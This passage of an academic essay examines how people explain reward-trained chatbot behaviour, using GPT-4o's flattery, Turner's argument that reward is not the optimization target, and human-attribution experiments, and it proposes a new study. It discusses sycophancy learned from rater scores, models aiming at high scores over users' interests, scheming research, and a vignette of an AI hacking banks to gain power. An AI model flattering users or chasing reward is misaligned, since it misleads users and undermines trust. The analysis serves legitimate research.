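Chatbots trained on ratings are harder to classify. If we treat each complete response as one output and the conversation ends there, training resembles the bandit problem. But a model writes word by word, each word becomes part of the input for the next, and the score depends on the whole response. The model can therefore learn to begin with a sentence that earns no reward but leads to a better answer. Butlin accepts that a system can learn for the sake of later rewards without representing which situations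 its actions lead to, so these chatbots seem to meet his conditions if we treat each word as an output. The case is stronger for systems trained on long tasks, such as writing and testing software, where each action changes what the system faces next.

Goals in Butlin's sense are standards that come from a system's history. He says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. So a system could have the goal of earning high ratings in this sense without treating ratings as something to aim at.

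Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that trained systems probably won't aim mainly at reward. He imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever processing led to the action, and that processing was about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns that the button changes its behaviour, its training has given it no reason to press the button. Turner adds that selection by some standard need not produce creatures that pursue that standard. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but most people want food, friends and sex, and don't try to have as many descendants as possible.

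His argument relies on the difference between selection for and selection of, though he doesn't use Sober's terms. If the robot earns a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then robots that seek reward, robots that seek the goal and robots that seek red things all score equally well, so training favours all three.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that scores often would distinguish a system that picks whatever it expects to earn reward from one that just tries to complete the task. If the first system understands the world well, it will tend to score higher, so he would usually expect training to favour it over time. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, applied this to human feedback. Ratings nearly always differ a little from any other sensible aim, so a system can almost always gain slightly by working out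 which response the rater will score highest. Christiano also thought the comparison with people was weak, because much in the human brain besides learning from reward shapes what people want.

Turner's reply to the argument from selection depends partly on what a system is like before it starts to earn rewards. He allows that if a system already acts on thoughts about reward, training could strengthen those thoughts. He also notes that he hadn't analysed reinforcement learning that begins with a pretrained language model. Chatbots are usually trained this way, and the model's earlier training text may include a great deal about ratings and how to earn them. In 2023 he also limited his essay to one family of training methods, which includes the rule in the toy example. Others would restrict his conclusion further. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted on an online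 forum, reports that the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of methods.

GPT-4o's flattery could come from a mere habit of praising people, an aim of pleasing the user, or an aim of scoring well. Researchers could test these explanations by telling a model that whoever grades its answer marks down praise, while the user still obviously wants some. A model that aimed at the score should stop flattering, and one that aimed to please the user should continue. A model with only the habit would probably continue as well, so to tell these two apart, researchers would also need users who dislike praise. Even these tests could mislead, because further training may change what a model does in tests without changing what drives it. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* gives this possibility as a reason to look for evidence beyond behaviour.

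## How would people be expected to explain reward-trained AI behaviour?

Lombrozo and Carey's story about Fred's gophers is close enough to reward training to suggest which explanations people would accept for a chatbot's flattery, although the researchers never asked anyone to explain an AI system.

| Fred's gophers | A flattering chatbot |
|---|---|
| Customers prefer gophers with pointy claws | Raters give flattering replies high scores |
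| Pointy claws damage weed roots | Flattery pleases the raters |
| Fred doesn't know why pointy claws are popular | The developer doesn't know why these replies score well |
| Fred gives all his gophers pointy claws | Training makes flattery more common |

In both cases, a feature becomes common because of an effect that its maker doesn't know about. If people judge chatbots as they judge gophers, we can use the experiments to predict when people will accept "because flattery pleases people" as an explanation of why a chatbot flatters.

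### Predictions from the experiments

People who know a behaviour's history should accept a functional explanation most often if the developer intended the effect, less often if the developer rewarded it unintentionally, and least often if the behaviour is a by-product. In the first experiment, acceptance rates for the corresponding histories were 86%, 50% and 17%. The prediction covers only the order, since acceptance after a single NICE story reached 72% in a later experiment. For OpenAI's models, most people should accept that ChatGPT is supportive because support helps users. People should be divided on whether GPT-4o flattered because flattery pleased people. Few should accept a functional explanation of the goblin references that spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

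The goblins would make a poor test, though, because a goblin has no obvious use in a reply about computer code. People might reject the explanation for that reason, without considering the history. A fair test needs a by-product that looks useful, like the echo in the caves that Sally enlarged by mistake.

In the fourth experiment, acceptance rose from 58% to 81% when readers had seen Fred copy two other popular features without understanding them. People should therefore accept a functional explanation of flattery more often after learning that training regularly strengthens behaviour that raters like for reasons the developer hasn't noticed. This prediction is tentative because the evidence for the effect of generality is fairly weak. Fred was also the maker in all three stories, so examples from the same chatbot are more likely to raise acceptance than a general remark about the industry.

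Most people who use a chatbot know nothing about its training history. Liquin and Lombrozo's work predicts that they will rely on structure-function fit, so they should readily accept functional explanations of behaviour that suits an obvious goal, whether or not anyone rewarded it. There are signs of this in Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, which analyses discussions on Reddit. Users noticed that ChatGPT often ended its replies by offering to do something more, and some thought the offers were meant to keep people engaged. They may be right, but the offers would suit that goal just as well if the model had copied them from customer-service emails.

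People's explanations of a chatbot's behaviour should also affect what they expect it to do in new situations. In Lombrozo's experiments with invented plants, people who read a functional explanation of a feature relied a little more on shared functions when they judged other plants. Someone who thinks a chatbot flatters because flattery pleases people should therefore expect it to do other pleasing things, such as agreeing with a user's mistakes. Someone who thinks it picked up a habit of praise from its training text has less reason to expect this. The effect would probably be small, as it was for the plants.

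### Is training more like Fred's business or like evolution?

About half of the students in the first experiment accepted a functional explanation of NICE stories, but 94% of those who read about natural selection accepted one for features such as the lemur's large eyes. People could accept functional explanations of reward-trained AI behaviour at either rate.

Many people have probably never heard that companies adjust a chatbot according to scores, so they would have to learn this from the story, as readers had to learn about Fred. They may also find it odd that a company doesn't know why its own product behaves as it does.

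People may even refuse to believe that a developer did not know what its AI would do. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American adults about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In one version, the developer's own tests had shown that the system could attack banks, and the developer released it anyway. In another, the developer had never run the tests. Participants gave the developer similar ratings for causing the harm and deserving blame in both versions. Blame differs from explanation, and people can blame a company for not running tests. But if people assume that developers generally know what they are making, they may read a NICE story about a chatbot as a Design story. Acceptance would then be high for a reason unrelated to unintended effects.

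Training is closer to evolution than to Fred's story in one respect. Fred sees that pointy claws are popular and decides to produce them, but OpenAI did not decide that GPT-4o should flatter people. In the first experiment, nearly all readers of the NICE stories accepted that the thing was that way because its maker wanted it to be, while no reader of the natural selection stories accepted a similar answer. People who know GPT-4o's history should therefore also rarely accept "because OpenAI wanted it to". The raters may not have noticed that flattery influenced them either, whereas Fred's customers seem to know what they want from a gopher. If readers rejected the functional explanation of the claws because they expected to hear Fred's reason, they should accept one more often in a story about training, since nobody in it has a reason for the flattery.

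People also know operant conditioning, a form of reward training, from their pets, though none of Lombrozo and Carey's stories used it. Someone who compares a chatbot to a dog that learns to sit for biscuits has a familiar pattern to apply. The comparison also suggests a motive, since most owners would say the dog sits because it *wants* a biscuit.

Acceptance of a functional explanation for a single story about training seems more likely than not to exceed 50%. But acceptance could be high because readers assume an intention that the story didn't mention, either the developer's or the chatbot's.

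### Wants, rewards and functions

Lombrozo and Carey asked participants about things like caves, hats and claws, which can't have desires, so there was little temptation to explain them that way. In the selection experiment, participants could say that lemurs have large eyes because the lemurs wanted them, but nobody did. More people would probably explain a chatbot's behaviour by saying that it wants people to like it.

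The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs, desires and goals. People do this easily, and even simple moving shapes can seem to have a purpose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes AI systems as an especially clear case of something that invites such descriptions, but argues that this is not evidence that a system has intentions. Experts also describe AI in this way. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on AI "scheming", in which a model seems to pursue hidden goals, for describing models in terms of beliefs and preferences that the findings often don't justify.

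This makes a simple repeat of the gopher experiment hard to interpret. "Because flattery pleases people" could mean that training made flattery common because it pleased people, or that pleasing people is the chatbot's own reason for flattering. A participant who accepts it may be thinking of the second meaning and have no view about training.

The experiments also give little evidence about another common explanation of trained systems, that they behave as they do "to get reward". The equivalent for Fred's gophers would be that they have pointy claws because pointy claws sell well. Participants could answer that the claws damage weed roots, that Fred wanted them or that Fred had modified the gophers, but Lombrozo and Carey never offered sales as an answer.

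The closest Lombrozo and Carey came to testing "because it scored well" was an answer in their selection experiment, that lemurs with bigger eyes had produced more offspring over several generations. Having more offspring, like good sales or a high score, is the kind of success that makes a feature spread. Of the 18 people who read about natural selection, 17 accepted this kind of answer, but only 12 of the 18 who read about artificial selection did. Those who accepted it also found it more satisfying for natural selection, rating it 5.06 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.58 for artificial selection. Lombrozo and Carey suggest that the answer may have seemed awkward for artificial selection because it left out the anthropologists. "Because it scored well" might seem incomplete in the same way if it leaves out the people who gave the scores.

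Even this answer is not a close match for "to get reward". To say that big-eyed lemurs had more offspring is to report what happened, whereas "to get reward" can mean several things:

- Flattery became common because it scored well in training.
- The function of flattery is to earn high scores.
- The chatbot is trying to earn high scores.

Someone can accept the first claim and reject the last, so if a survey offers only "it flatters to get reward", researchers can't tell which claim a "yes" supports.

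### What people say about self-driving cars

Some direct evidence about purposes comes from a study of driving. For *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) made 14 short animated scenes of a blue car dealing with traffic. In one, it turns right and stops for two pedestrians. They showed 54 Americans seven scenes each. The instructions called the vehicle a "self-driving car" for half the participants and a "car" for the rest.

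Participants described what the car did. They also said why it took these actions over others to reach its goal, how the scene influenced it, and what changes to the scene would make it act differently. Another 382 people then rated all the answers except the descriptions on several qualities, including how satisfying they were and how much they referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions.

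The more an answer seemed to refer to goals, the better people thought it was, and this predicted their ratings better than references to other road users or traffic rules did. One answer, rated 4.8 out of 5, said that the car had acted to obey the law and keep the pedestrians safe. People also mentioned purposes without being asked to, and the researchers counted wording such as "to let" or "wait to" in 38% of the plain descriptions. This count is broad, because it includes "have to", which need not express a purpose, while "in order to" accounted for only 13 matches.

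Calling the car "self-driving" made no detectable difference to the quality of the explanations (p = 0.44) or to how much they seemed to refer to goals (p = 0.40). In the researchers' Bayesian analysis, the data were about 50 times more likely if the label had no effect than if it had one. This is good evidence that people will write about a machine's goals as readily as a driver's. It is weaker evidence that they *accept* the same explanations for both, because every rater saw the car described as self-driving in the questions about explanation quality.

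The experiment also made it easy to talk about goals, because the writers knew where the car was going and one of the prompts mentioned "its goal". Explanations written for that prompt were no better than those about what had influenced the car. Both did slightly better than the answers about changing the scene, but those answers were at a disadvantage because saying how the car could have acted differently doesn't necessarily explain why it acted as it did.

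Gyevnar and colleagues group goals, desires, intentions and functions together as teleological explanations, whereas Lombrozo and Carey's experiments depended on keeping functions and intentions apart. The driving questions were also about single actions, and participants learned nothing about how the car had come to drive as it did. "It stopped to let them cross" cites a present goal. A question about reward would be more like "Why do these cars tend to brake so early?"

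### What people say about chatbots

Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments made on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Some users said that ChatGPT flatters people because human raters reward it for doing so, some said that OpenAI designed it to, and some said that users bring out the flattery by the way they write. The explanation about raters describes a NICE history, and the one about OpenAI describes a design history. Some users called flattery a "byproduct" of training, but they meant that training had rewarded it without anyone intending this, so it would belong with the gophers' claws and not with the accidental echo.

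So some people think of unintended reward without a researcher's help, which suggests they would not find a story about it very strange. But people who join a forum about ChatGPT and discuss its flattery probably know more about training than most. Their posts also can't show which explanations they would reject.

Other users look for a motive in the chatbot. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) examined how people respond to manipulative replies. Participants speculated about technical design, but they also attributed intentions, goals or social motives to the model. Their explanations affected whether they blamed the model, its designers or themselves. One person can hold both kinds of theory, and might say that ratings made a chatbot flatter users and later that it wants to be liked. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that informal and technical accounts coexist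 even among researchers.

People are more cautious when researchers ask about minds directly. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 470 Americans without special knowledge of AI to rate language models on 40 mental capacities. Some first watched a five-minute video that presented the models as machines, tools or companions. The capacities that the researchers called emotional, which included having intentions, averaged 2.15 on a seven-point scale after the companion video and 1.62 in the other groups. Presenting the models as companions could raise the ratings, but they stayed near the bottom of the scale.

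These low ratings are consistent with the driving study because, as Gyevnar and colleagues point out, people can find it convenient to explain a machine by its goals without believing that it has a mind. Researchers therefore can't infer how people explain a machine from whether they think it has a mind, or the reverse.

Every video also contained the same short introduction to how language models learn from data. People who watched the machine or tool video did not rate the models' mental capacities differently from people who watched no video, so learning a little about training may not make people less inclined to see intentions. However, Chen and colleagues didn't test the introduction separately, and the ratings were already so low that they had little room to fall.

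People can explain the same words differently depending on who they think wrote them. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), 59 people gave reasons for replies that didn't fit the conversation. Some believed a person had written the replies, and others believed an AI had. For the AI, the odds of calling a reply a misunderstanding were about 18 times as high, although with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to about 70. The odds of calling it irony were about a fifth as high. The label mattered a great deal here, unlike in the driving study, perhaps because an odd remark lacks the obvious purpose of stopping for pedestrians.

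Carro and Lagnado provide evidence that seeing an AI as a cause is different from thinking it has an aim. When the user in their story told the system to make money by hacking banks, people rated the system's causal role at 62 out of 100. When the user asked only for money and the system chose to hack, the rating was about 80. In a third version, the system also chose its own goal of gaining power, and the rating was 78. The system's choice of method seems to have raised the rating, with no detectable further increase when it also chose the goal.

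None of these studies gave people different histories for the same behaviour, the way Lombrozo and Carey did with the caves. A limited search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that varied an AI system's training history in this way, though one may exist. For now, the predictions about chatbots are based on experiments that used stories about gophers, hats and lemurs.

### One flattering chatbot, three histories

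Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Every participant could read that Nora's company makes a chatbot that comments on people's short stories. The company scores its replies, and a training program automatically makes high-scoring kinds of reply more common. By the end, the chatbot praises almost every story, which makes writers feel good. Each participant would also read one of three histories:

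- **Design:** Nora wants writers to feel good and knows that praise has this effect, so she tells the people who score the replies to favour praise.
- **NICE:** The people who score the replies are writers themselves. Praise makes them feel good, so they give it higher scores. Neither they nor Nora notice that this is happening.
- **By-product:** The scores depend only on how well the chatbot finds spelling mistakes. The changes that improve its spelling happen to make it praise people more as well.

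If praise didn't make writers feel good, the chatbot would have ended up praising them less in the Design and NICE versions, but just as much in the by-product version. Asking participants about this would show whether they had understood the story.

Participants would then judge several answers to "Why does the chatbot praise people's stories?" The functional answer would be that praise makes writers feel good. Another would be that replies with praise got higher scores, which is the kind of answer that was missing about gopher sales. Three separate answers would be that Nora wanted the chatbot to praise people, that the chatbot wants writers to like it, and that it wants high scores. The researchers would also ask whether the praise is *for* making writers feel good, since Joo and colleagues found that people can give a thing a purpose that doesn't explain it.

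People use "wants" loosely, so it would help to ask what they expect the chatbot to do in new situations. In one, a writer says she hates praise, but praise still earns high scores. In another, the writer loves praise, but every compliment now loses points. If the chatbot knows these facts, each view of it leads to a different pair of expectations.

| What the participant thinks is behind the praise | The writer hates praise, but it earns points | The writer loves praise, but it loses points |
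|---|---|---|
| A habit | Keeps praising | Keeps praising |
| An aim to please writers | Stops | Keeps praising |
| An aim to score well | Keeps praising | Stops |

If a participant accepted the functional answer but still expected praise in both situations, that would be good evidence that they were explaining how the habit arose rather than attributing an aim to the chatbot. The researchers would need to tell participants that no further training takes place, because otherwise someone who sees only a habit could expect the lost points to weaken it.

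To test generality, half of the participants in each group could first read about two other behaviours of the same chatbot with the same kind of history. An extra group could learn only that the chatbot praises people. If this group accepted the functional answer about as often as readers of the Design version, they would probably be relying on fit or assuming that somebody had designed the praise. The answer about what Nora wanted would help to tell these two possibilities apart.

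The experiment would need more people than Lombrozo and Carey used. If the true rates for Design and NICE were 86% and 59%, about 40 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 58% to 81% after extra examples would take about 60 per group. If the real rise were half as large, the experiment would need about 270 per group, or roughly 1,600 people for the three histories with and without the examples.

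The NICE version would show whether people treat training like Fred's business or like evolution. Acceptance near 94% would suggest that they treat it like evolution, provided that acceptance was also high among participants who denied that Nora or the chatbot wanted anything. If it was high only among participants who thought one of them wanted something, the similarity to evolution would be misleading, because those participants would have interpreted the story as one about intentions. If people accepted the functional answer as often for the by-product as for the NICE version, they would be explaining the chatbot's praise by its current effects, regardless of its origin.
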